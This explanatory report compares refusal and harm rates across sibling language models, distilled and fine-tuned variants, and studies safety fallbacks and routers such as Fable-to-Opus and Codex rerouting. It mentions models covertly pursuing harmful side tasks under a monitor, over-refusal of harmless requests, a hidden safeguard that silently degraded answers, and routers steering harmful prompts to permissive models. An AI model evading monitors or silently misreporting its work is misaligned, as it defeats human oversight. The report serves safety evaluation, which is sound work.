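Haiku refused slightly more often than Opus in both tests, by about two of 61 coding requests and three or four of 112 computer tasks. Haiku also helped with 98.9% of the permitted security requests, so it was not refusing everything that looked risky. Opus was clearly better at resisting prompt injection. Haiku was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded in 24.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% in coding.

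The gap between generations was much larger than the gap between models of the same generation. Attackers succeeded against the older Haiku 4.5 in 83.2% of cases on the same benchmark, so a bank that left it in the pool would have a model far more vulnerable to attack behind the same address.

A smaller model can also be safer in some ways. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. On one test, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49%. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

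Anthropic's Mythos Preview was more permissive than Opus 4.6, a smaller and less capable model. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a harm rate of 2.16% for Mythos Preview and 0.73% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from requests about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the tests. But it refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, while Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.41% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.71%.

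### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models, which it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs (distillation). In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared each distilled model with its base model. They asked the models risky questions in Chinese and tested whether the models could recognise risky content in multiple-choice questions. Each cell shows the result before and after distillation.

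| Base model | Harm rate | Refusal of risky questions | Risky content recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Math 1.5B | 15.8% → 7.1% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 51.5% → 54.4% |
| Qwen Math 7B | 7.1% → 3.0% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 70.0% → 66.5% |
| Llama 8B | 3.7% → 3.0% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 69.2% → 76.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.0% → 1.3% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 91.6% → 81.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.0% → 0.9% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 87.7% → 82.1% |
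| Llama 70B | 6.9% → 3.5% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 87.4% → 82.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe. Their recognition scores support this for four of the six models, and all six became worse at recognising discrimination. However, harm rates fell for four models and rose only for the two that had given no harmful answers before distillation. Among the distilled models, harm rates did not consistently rise or fall with size. The 32B model had the lowest rate, while the 70B model's was only slightly higher than those of the 7B and 8B models, at 16 harmful answers out of 463 compared with 14.

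Zhou and colleagues found that the distilled 70B model was less safe than its base model on every test in English. The first four rows give the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (base) | Distilled R1 70B | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies and government rules | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of code execution | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
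| Deceptive messages | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, fully or partly | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

The student did worse than both its base model and its teacher on policies and code execution. It also refused more harmless requests than either, although the difference from the base model was small (13 refusals against 8 in 250 requests).

In Chinese, the same pair of models showed the opposite change in harm rate. The two teams used different questions and graders, so language may not be the only reason for the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese examples in the distillation data helped the smaller Llama model, which had seen little Chinese before. This might also apply to the 70B version. A bank that serves customers in several languages would have to test refusals in each of them.

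A distilled model is also easy to confuse with its teacher. Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, reported that DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 12% of 1,260 test inputs, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. But they tested the distilled 70B version, so their result does not describe the full R1.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

The comparisons with DeepSeek's models do not show which part of the training changed their refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. Using only harmless instructions, they distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into small models from the same families that had already learned to refuse. With the usual chat format, the small Llama model's harm rate on one benchmark rose from 12% to 40%,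 and the small Qwen model's rose from 18% to 31%. On another benchmark, the small Gemma model's harm rate rose from 16% to 51%.

Removing the special markers that separate the speakers' turns reduced the harm rates to 30% for Llama, 18% for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, but the students also improved less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most, but their results suggest that it also matters whether the teacher's and student's formats match. The Llama student's harm rate was 13% when only the student used the chat format and 11% when only the teacher did, but much higher when both or neither did. A mismatch may have made the distillation less effective overall.

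A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own customers' questions could have the same problem without a teacher. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. (The "routing" in the title happens inside one network.) They gave copies of each model extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, after which the copies had a harm rate of zero on a standard set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the versions on general instructions with no harmful requests or refusals, and retested them. The table gives harm rates, averaged over two training runs.

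| Model and extra safety training | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | Adapter, 100 examples | Adapter, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
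| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

In the worst result, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the harm rate from 0% to 85.7%. A perfect score before fine-tuning did not protect this model, which ended up with a higher harm rate than the Llama model without extra safety training. A second harmless dataset gave similar results. Harm rates were still above 50% when the examples chosen were those expected to conflict least with refusals.

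An operator would probably notice the damage from full fine-tuning, because the same Llama model also lost 14 points on the MMLU exam benchmark. Adapters are more worrying in practice, because the bank could easily miss the damage if it tested only the quality of the model's answers. After adapter training on 5,000 examples, the model had lost only two points on MMLU but gave harmful answers to 58.8% of harmful requests.

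The fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's internal state from a safe model into its damaged version, they restored 97% of the original preference for refusing over complying. Training on 10 safety examples was enough to return the harm rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. It is unclear whether much larger models are as fragile or as easy to repair.

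### Other reasons why siblings differ

The experiments above show that distillation and fine-tuning without refusals can weaken safety. Differences between sibling models such as Haiku and Sonnet may have other causes, including separate safety training. Training can change one kind of safety behaviour a great deal without improving all the others. OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model raised the model's score on difficult mental-health conversations from 27% to 93%, while its score on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%.

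Safety behaviour also differs between releases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training methods for the improvement. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on average than GPT-5.2 Instant on prohibited content. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more permitted ones. These comparisons are between finished models, so they do not isolate the effect of any one change in training.

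Small models may also be worse at using context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On social bias questions where the text clearly stated the answer, Haiku 4.5 was right 71% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 82% and Opus 4.1 91%. A model that misses such details might refuse a fraud investigator or accept a criminal's cover story. But better training can make up for at least some of this weakness. In long conversations designed to draw out harmful answers, Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some risk areas, often because it kept accepting what users had said about themselves. Haiku 4.5 failed at most 5% of the time in any area. None of these tests separates the effect of size from that of training, so small size is a plausible but unproven cause.

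The effect of filters around the models can be measured more directly, because testers can switch them on and off. Without filters, prompt injection in computer tasks succeeded 27.8% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% against Sonnet 4.5. With filters, the rates were 7.6% and 17.4%, so Haiku went from more vulnerable than Sonnet to less vulnerable. Anthropic also sells one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards.

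Filters can also make a large model more restrictive than a small one. Opus 5.5 has broader biology filters than Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 because Anthropic considers Opus more capable in that field. Its filters may therefore block a legitimate biology question that Haiku answers, even if Opus itself would have answered it.

### Does thinking longer change refusals?

Thinking can make the same model refuse more or less often. Anthropic tested its 2025 models with extended thinking off and on.

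| Model | Harm rate, off | Harm rate, on | Over-refusal, off | Over-refusal, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.60% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84% | 0.57% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Opus 4.1 | 1.55% | 0.94% | 0.13% | 0.04% |

Only the fall in Opus's harm rate seems too large to be chance, and only by a small margin. Anthropic found that thinking raised over-refusal in the next Opus model, Opus 4.5, instead of lowering it, although the rate stayed well below 1%.

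Thinking also affected political balance. Anthropic asked the models to argue for opposing political views and checked whether one side got a noticeably better answer. Without thinking, this happened 5.3% of the time with both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Across both modes, the rates were 10% for Haiku and 3.3% for Sonnet. If Anthropic ran the same number of tests in each mode, the rates with thinking were about 15% for Haiku and about 1% for Sonnet.

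The effect may vary because of what the reasoning covers. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 refused when its reasoning addressed whether a request was safe and concluded that it was not, and answered when safety did not come up. More thinking therefore helps only if it covers possible harm. R1 gave more safe answers than the non-reasoning V3 on general policy violations (51.6% compared with 38.8%), but far fewer on misuse of code execution (49.6% compared with 82.2%). However, the two models had different training, so thinking may not be the only cause of these differences.

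Anthropic's comparison covers only thinking on and off, not the steps between "low" and "max" effort. A bank that uses several effort levels would need to run its refusal tests at each one.

### Making siblings more consistent

A laboratory could train every model in a family on the same safety data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its six distilled versions on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with worked reasoning. The overall refusal rate on risky questions rose by 18.4 percentage points and the harm rate fell by 1.45 points, without a significant loss of reasoning ability. These overall figures do not show whether the models became more alike in their safety behaviour.

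Distillation data should include refusals, but copying a teacher's refusals does not always make a student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe after learning from the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini. They may have amplified the teacher's own failures, which occurred in 3.1% of tests. *SafeSteer* had more success, since its students learned from the overcautious teacher without becoming overcautious themselves. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that some larger, more capable teachers were worse than smaller ones at making certain students safe.

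The bank could add a few refusals to its fine-tuning data, along with harmless questions that look risky. Guo and colleagues' repairs suggest that a small number of refusals might be enough. But they checked the repaired models' abilities with general knowledge and reading tests, which would not show whether the models had started to refuse harmless questions.

Release tests should therefore compare siblings directly. According to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), evaluations of distilled models usually check whether the student kept the teacher's abilities, not its safety behaviour. Some laboratories already publish results for several siblings together. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covers the family's large, middle and small models.

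A useful comparison would test every model in the family on the same harmful and harmless requests, with the same grader, at each effort level, and with filters both on and off. It would also list the requests that the models handle differently, because two models with the same harm rate can fail on different requests. The test would also need to be large enough to find rare failures. In Anthropic's election test, Haiku 5.5 handled all 300 harmful requests safely and refused one of 300 legitimate ones, but its true harm rate could still be as high as 1%.

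## Routing risky requests to a weaker or a more careful model

Models handle risky requests differently, so an operator can benefit from choosing which model gets them. In a *capability-based fallback*, the operator protects others from the user by sending dangerous technical requests to a less capable model, which gives less help to a person planning an attack. Anthropic does this for its strongest public models, and OpenAI has done it in Codex, its coding agent. To protect the users themselves, ChatGPT has moved people in emotional conversations to a model that reasons more carefully.

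### How a request moves from Fable to Opus

Suppose an analyst on the bank's fraud team uploads a suspicious program that a customer received by email to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens next.

1. Safety classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and data from connected apps. The uploaded program can therefore trigger them even if the analyst's own message is harmless.
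2. If a classifier flags the request, Anthropic blocks it on Fable and re-runs it on an Opus model in the same conversation.
3. The analyst sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The menu stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. She can go back to Fable, but the program is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

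Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. If the analyst has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses, and she can edit her message or send it to a weaker model herself.

When a classifier blocks Claude Fable 5, Opus can answer instead, but developers who build on Claude have to request this fallback in every call or they receive a refusal, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. If the classifier stops Fable in the middle of an answer, Opus continues from the text already on the screen, so anything risky that Fable has written stays there. If the block comes before the first word, the reply starts with Opus's text. The response record names the model that answered, but users of a developer's app learn about the switch only if the app tells them.

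Changing models normally loses the discount on stored input, as in the earlier example of a switch from Fable to Sonnet. Anthropic compensates for this after a fallback. According to Bricken and colleagues, it charged 10% of the usual input price for the stored part of the conversation, instead of the 125% or more that a switch would normally cost.

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before the model produced any output. By September 2026 it charged for these requests in biology and two other subjects, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose the subjects where false alarms were rarest and kept blocked cybersecurity requests free, which implies that its cybersecurity classifier raised false alarms more often.

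### The destination depends on the subject

When Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, it fell back to Opus 4.8 on every topic related to biology or cybersecurity. By August, biology requests went to the newer Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the separate rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The table shows which model answers a flagged request.

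| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology with possible weapons uses | Work on building frontier language models | Attempts to copy the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, after a dispute described below | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, September 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | None, request blocked |
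| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | None, request blocked |

Opus 5 can receive biology requests from Fable because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable at long biological research tasks, which worry the company most. But Opus 5 is capable enough at cybersecurity that it may hand over some requests to another model, such as those to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or to look for flaws in a compiled program. It still helps programmers find flaws in source code. The fraud analyst's request could therefore fall back from Opus 5 as well as from Fable.

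### Why a weaker answer can be better than a refusal

Classifiers cannot see what a person intends, so a laboratory has to act on a probability. Let $p$ be the chance that the person behind a request means harm. An answer from the strong model is worth $V$ to an honest user and does damage $H$ in the hands of a malicious one. For the weaker model, these values are $v$ and $h$. Sending the request to the weaker model is better than letting the strong one answer when

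$$p\,(H-h) > (1-p)(V-v),$$

and refusing is better than using the weaker model when

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,v.$$

Suppose $V = 1$, $v = 0.8$, $H = 1{,}000$ and $h = 100$. The laboratory should then use the weaker model once the chance of malice exceeds about 1 in 4,500, and refuse once it exceeds about 1 in 126. Without a weaker model, it would have to refuse at about 1 in 1,000. With the weaker model available, the laboratory therefore intervenes in more conversations but refuses in fewer. An honest user sent to the weaker model loses only part of the answer's value, which is a reason to accept a classifier with many false alarms.

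The result depends on how much less damage the weaker model can do. If $h$ were 900 instead of 100, the weaker model would never be the best choice, because refusing would be better whenever suspicion was high enough to justify not using the strong model.

### Fewer false alarms in biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting that many people with harmless questions would get a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

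In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. Fable could now explain lab results and symptoms, and give doctors more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

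Some of these cases are hard even for an expert to tell apart. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A request to do similar work could come from a drug company or a poisoner. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

The 85% figure is the reduction in all biology fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. Of every 1,000 earlier fallbacks, about 150 would remain, and the announcement does not estimate how many of those are false alarms. It states that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but gives no rate for the dangerous requests it misses. The drop is large partly because the original block was broad.

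### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that degraded or altered the model's answers to certain requests, and the user had no way to know. WinBuzzer describes the targets as suspected distillation attempts, but the Anthropic post it quotes refers to "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models.

Researchers objected immediately. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken a model's help with machine-learning research without telling the user, and warned that this could silently damage many kinds of work. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect thought Anthropic was starting to block others from advancing as it had. Within days Anthropic apologised, and on June 11 it announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those in biology and cybersecurity.

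Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the affected requests would be concentrated among people who build and test models. Suppose a researcher gives Fable 200 problems about training infrastructure, of which it would normally solve 90%. If the safeguard interfered with 40 of them and lowered the success rate on those to 50%, the score would fall to 82%. Unaware of the interference, the researcher would report 82% as Fable's ability. If the fallback were visible, the researcher could exclude those 40 answers.

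Anthropic warned that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, because each notice shows people where the classifier reacts, and that false alarms might increase while it adjusted the classifiers. Making the safeguard visible also did not address the complaint about competition. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic gave its own frontier research more freedom than it gave outside researchers who wanted to use its best models.

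### OpenAI's rerouting of cybersecurity requests

OpenAI introduced a similar fallback in Codex four months before Fable's launch. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, the level at which a model could remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI's systems could automatically send requests with elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2, an older general model.

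OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the monitor behind this rerouting, itself a small cascade. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model sorts the content into low-risk work, high-risk work with legitimate uses, or harmful action. OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the reasoning model on difficult cases labelled by experts, including borderline requests and jailbreaks that had worked against an earlier version.

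| What the reasoning model checked | Share of risky cases it caught | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On these hard cases, the monitor missed about 22% of risky prompts, and almost two thirds of its alarms about prompts were false. Error rates in ordinary traffic would be different, because most requests are easier to classify. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous requests.

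*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports of false alarms from developers whose ordinary work had triggered the monitor, including one who was only reorganising a user interface. Codex showed a notice and recorded which model answered. After repeated flags, it could reroute all requests from an account, including those unrelated to security.

It is less clear how much the switch to GPT-5.2 limited an attacker. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 77.6% of a set of security challenges that involve breaking into prepared systems, and GPT-5.2 solved 67.7%, so a rerouted attacker would have kept most of the ability this test measures. The gap may be wider in real attacks, which take many steps and demand consistency. On OSWorld, which tests longer desktop tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 37.9%. GPT-5.2 also followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy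 slightly more reliably, so some of the protection may have come from its refusals rather than its lower ability.

### Stricter rules without a change of model

OpenAI later developed a way to restrict risky users without switching them to another model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains that the company trained the model to refuse more requests on subjects with dangerous uses when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. These users keep the same model for ordinary work, so quality doesn't drop on harmless requests. But the protection depends on the strong model continuing to refuse under pressure. When requests fall back to a weaker model instead, a user who talks that model out of a refusal still gets only the weaker model's help.

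Astra's safeguards can also interrupt a task. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may have to review a flagged action before work continues, while a task running through a developer's own software stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

An operator that builds on OpenAI's cybersecurity models could face a larger disruption, because OpenAI can temporarily suspend access after too much suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. If the operator attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so a bank's entire staff could lose access because of one employee.

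Both companies let some professionals avoid these restrictions by proving who they are. OpenAI began its programme on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies the programme by noting that a request to find weaknesses in code can come from the code's owner or from an intruder. By November 2026 the programme had two levels. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only the higher level, Daybreak Red, reduced them on Astra. Anthropic offered verified security teams fewer restrictions on Opus 5 but not on Opus 5.5.

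The bank's fraud team could apply to OpenAI's programme, but the bank could not use the relaxed settings in its help desk because OpenAI forbids them in services for customers. The same model may therefore answer a question from an employee but refuse it from a customer.

### Sending distressed users to a more careful model

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing automatic model switching for emotional conversations in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such subjects with extra care. The system chose the model separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

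Turley was responding to "strong reactions" from people who used GPT-4o. OpenAI had returned that model to paying users' menus only the month before, after complaints about its removal. Now a different model could answer a sad or angry message in the middle of a conversation. People who valued GPT-4o's manner would be most likely to lose it when talking about something painful.

The switch was also less visible than Anthropic's. Fable's users see a notice and a label, whereas Turley promised only that ChatGPT would tell users which model was in use if they asked, and a user who did not suspect a change would have no reason to ask.

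Choosing the model message by message keeps one sad remark from changing the model for the rest of the day. However, signs of distress often build up over several messages. If a person describes a crisis and then asks for a pharmacy's opening hours, the second message looks harmless on its own, and a system that judged it alone would switch away from the careful model at the wrong moment. Anthropic's fallback avoids this problem by staying on Opus until the user changes the model.

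ChatGPT still used safety switching in September 2026, after the test had ended. By then, Plus and Pro subscribers got both quick and reasoned answers from the same model, so more careful reasoning no longer required a model that responded in a different manner.

More reasoning does not guarantee a better reply to someone in distress. In the tests in the previous section, longer thinking changed Claude's harm rates only slightly, and DeepSeek-R1 was safer only when its reasoning addressed possible harm. The benefit of ChatGPT's switch therefore depends on how OpenAI trained the model that receives the conversation, as well as on how long that model thinks.

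### Can a router find the safest model?

*False Floors* tested a more general form of safety routing, in which a router chooses the model least likely to give a harmful answer. It used recorded answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. An answer counted as harmful if either of two AI judges had rated it harmful.

For each model $i$, a simple statistical model learned from the words of a request $x$ to predict the probability $p_i(x)$ of a harmful answer. The router then picked the model with the lowest value of

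$$w\,p_i(x) + (1-w)\,\bar p_i,$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the average prediction for model $i$ over all requests. With $w = 1$, the router relies entirely on its prediction for the request. With $w = 0$, it always picks the same model. The training data determined $w$.

The test requests came from categories absent from the training data, since a safety router has to deal with new kinds of misuse. The researchers compared the router with the single model that had the lowest harm rate on the training requests and with the single model that had the lowest harm rate on the test requests. An operator could identify the second model only in hindsight. The table gives average harm rates for pools of different sizes.

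| Models in the pool | Best single model in hindsight | Router | Single model chosen on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router does worse than the model chosen in hindsight at every pool size. With all 44 models, it could not have done better, because in each round of testing at least one model gave no harmful answers. Compared with the model an operator could actually have chosen, the router does better by an average of 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points, but the median difference is zero.

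Almost none of this small lead came from matching models to requests. For most pools, the router sent every test request to the model the operator would have chosen without it. With 44 models, training set $w$ to zero in all five rounds, so the router used one model for every request in a round. It chose the same model as the baseline in three rounds, and the whole 3.1-point lead came from the two rounds in which it chose a different one.

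The router did much better on familiar kinds of request. When the researchers split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in training, it beat even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Such a router could help a service whose users never find new kinds of misuse, but a laboratory cannot count on that.

The size of these effects is uncertain. With 44 models, the advantage of choosing a model in hindsight fell from 11.3 points to 1.2 when the researchers used only one of the two judges. Three of the seven collections of safety tests met the standard the researchers had set in advance for showing that hindsight matters more with unfamiliar requests. The finding that the router settles on one model held under either judge.

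Choosing the model with the lowest harm rate can also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Among the 44 models, the one with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Like Claude Haiku 3.5 in the previous section, it was safe partly because it refused too much. If the bank chose a model by harm rate alone, more customers asking how to protect their cards would get a refusal.

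### What these results mean for fallbacks

*False Floors* did not test capability-based fallback, and its measure of harm would miss the main benefit because it records whether an answer was harmful but not how much it would help an attacker. Opus 5 could answer as many dangerous biology questions as Fable and still be the safer model to route them to if its answers were less useful for making a weapon. To measure that difference, a laboratory would have to compare what people can achieve with each model.

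Anthropic's classifiers also have a different task. They have to recognise a few dangerous subjects, rather than predict which of many models will refuse, and Anthropic has already decided where to send requests about each one. They can also react to a file or a search result that arrives after work has begun, whereas the routers in *False Floors* saw only the initial request. On a test of agents that meet malicious instructions while working, even a perfect router that saw only the initial request would have lowered the harm rate by at most two points, partly because the best single model was already almost always safe.

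The router's difficulty with unfamiliar requests probably carries over to safety classifiers. For requests from new categories, the router ranked a harmful case above a safe one about 65% of the time, compared with 86% for familiar categories (guessing would give 50%). A classifier that has learned from known routes to a biological weapon may likewise miss a new one, and the strong model would then answer. Anthropic's broad safety margin makes this less likely, but it also flags more requests from honest users.

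The paper's advice to compare a router with a realistic single model also applies here. Anthropic could avoid the risk of missed requests by giving everyone Opus 5, but then all users would lose Fable's abilities. The reason to use a fallback instead is that it keeps the stronger model available for most work. According to WinBuzzer, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Comparing only harm rates would miss this benefit.

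If the careful model is also good at ordinary conversation, OpenAI can make it ChatGPT's default instead of switching to it when a detector flags distress. People in distress would then get the careful model even when the detector would have missed their messages. OpenAI's October 2025 update, mentioned in the previous section, moved in this direction by greatly raising the default model's score on difficult mental-health conversations. After that, switching could improve responses much less for people who used the default model.

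## What can be promised about the safety of a routed system

A bank that answers customers with three models can't use one model's harm rate as its own, because the rate for the whole service depends on which model gets the harmful requests. Let $w_i$ be the share of harmful requests that model $i$ answers, and $h_i$ its harm rate on those requests. The customer gets each answer from one model, so the system's harm rate is

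$$H = \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

Suppose the small model gives harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests, the medium one to 1% and the large one to 0.5%. The system's rate then depends on how the router splits the harmful requests among the three models.

| Where the harmful requests go | Small | Middle | Large | System harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the large model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Same split as the bank's ordinary traffic | 70% | 25% | 5% | 3.1% |
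| Mostly to the small model, because they look easy | 90% | 8% | 2% | 3.7% |
| Mostly to the large model, because they look hard | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.0% |

The best model's safety score is correct for the routed system only if that model gets every harmful request. Averaging the models' scores by their share of ordinary traffic is also wrong if the router treats harmful requests differently from ordinary ones.

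The harm rate used in the formula must be each model's rate on the requests it receives, which may differ from its rate on a general test. Suppose half of all harmful requests are blunt and half have a plausible cover story, and the small model fails on 1% of the blunt ones and 7% of those with a cover story, for an average of 4%. If the router sends it all the requests with cover stories and nothing else, it adds 3.5 percentage points to the system's harm rate, rather than the 2 points calculated from its average.

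The share of harmful answers in all traffic is a different measure, because it also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one message in 10,000 is a harmful request, a service that complied with every such request would still give harmless answers 99.99% of the time.

### Three routers and 50 harmful prompts

Kassem and colleagues gave 50 harmful prompts to three of the RouteLLM routers described earlier, which chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. On the unmodified prompts, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers and Mistral gave only harmful ones, so the system's harm rate equals the share of prompts that went to Mistral.

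| Router | Sent to GPT-4o | Sent to Mistral-7B | System harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 96% | 96% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An operator who quoted GPT-4o's score would have promised a harmful-answer rate of 0%. None of the routers did better than random choice, although the Llama router was worse than random by only one prompt. The 0% is also uncertain, because with 50 prompts GPT-4o's true rate could be as high as about 6%. When the team reworded the prompts to be more persuasive, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 60% of them.

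The routers seemed to sort requests by subject instead of difficulty. Kassem and colleagues also tested them on simple questions that the weak model could answer as well as the strong one. The BERT router sent all the easy programming exercises and 98% of the simple arithmetic to GPT-4o, but only 45% of the writing tasks in another test. The training data may explain why harmful prompts went to Mistral. Of the 48 that the matrix-factorisation router sent there, 45 closely resembled examples in its training data. Voters may have preferred a weak model's answers to a strong model's refusals.

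Two commercial Amazon routers sent 69% and 10% of the harmful prompts to the stronger model in their pools. Kassem and colleagues did not report harm rates for the models in those pools, so the routed systems' harm rates are unknown. The router that sent 10% chose between two Claude models, and a small Claude model can be at least as cautious as a large one.

These models are old, and Mistral-7B was unusually permissive. Routing among the Claude models from the October 2025 tests, whose harm rates were all below 1.3%, would affect safety much less. No study seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. The closest is *False Floors*, but it tested routers designed to reduce harm rather than save money. The old result is still a warning for pools that mix well-protected and poorly protected models, such as the sample fallback list in OpenRouter's guide, which pairs Claude Sonnet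 with a hobbyist's model.

### A limit for every model in the pool

The bank might promise that no model it uses has a harm rate above 1% on a certain test. This does not limit the whole service to 1%, because the models may fail on different requests. If $r_i$ is model $i$'s harm rate on the full test, then

$$H \le \Pr[\text{at least one model would answer harmfully}] \le \sum_i r_i.$$

If three models each fail on a different 1% of requests, a router could in the worst case send each of those requests to the model that fails on it, and the system would fail on 3% of requests. Some fallback rules make this outcome likely. If the service treats a refusal as a failed attempt and tries the next model, it will pass a harmful request from model to model until one complies.

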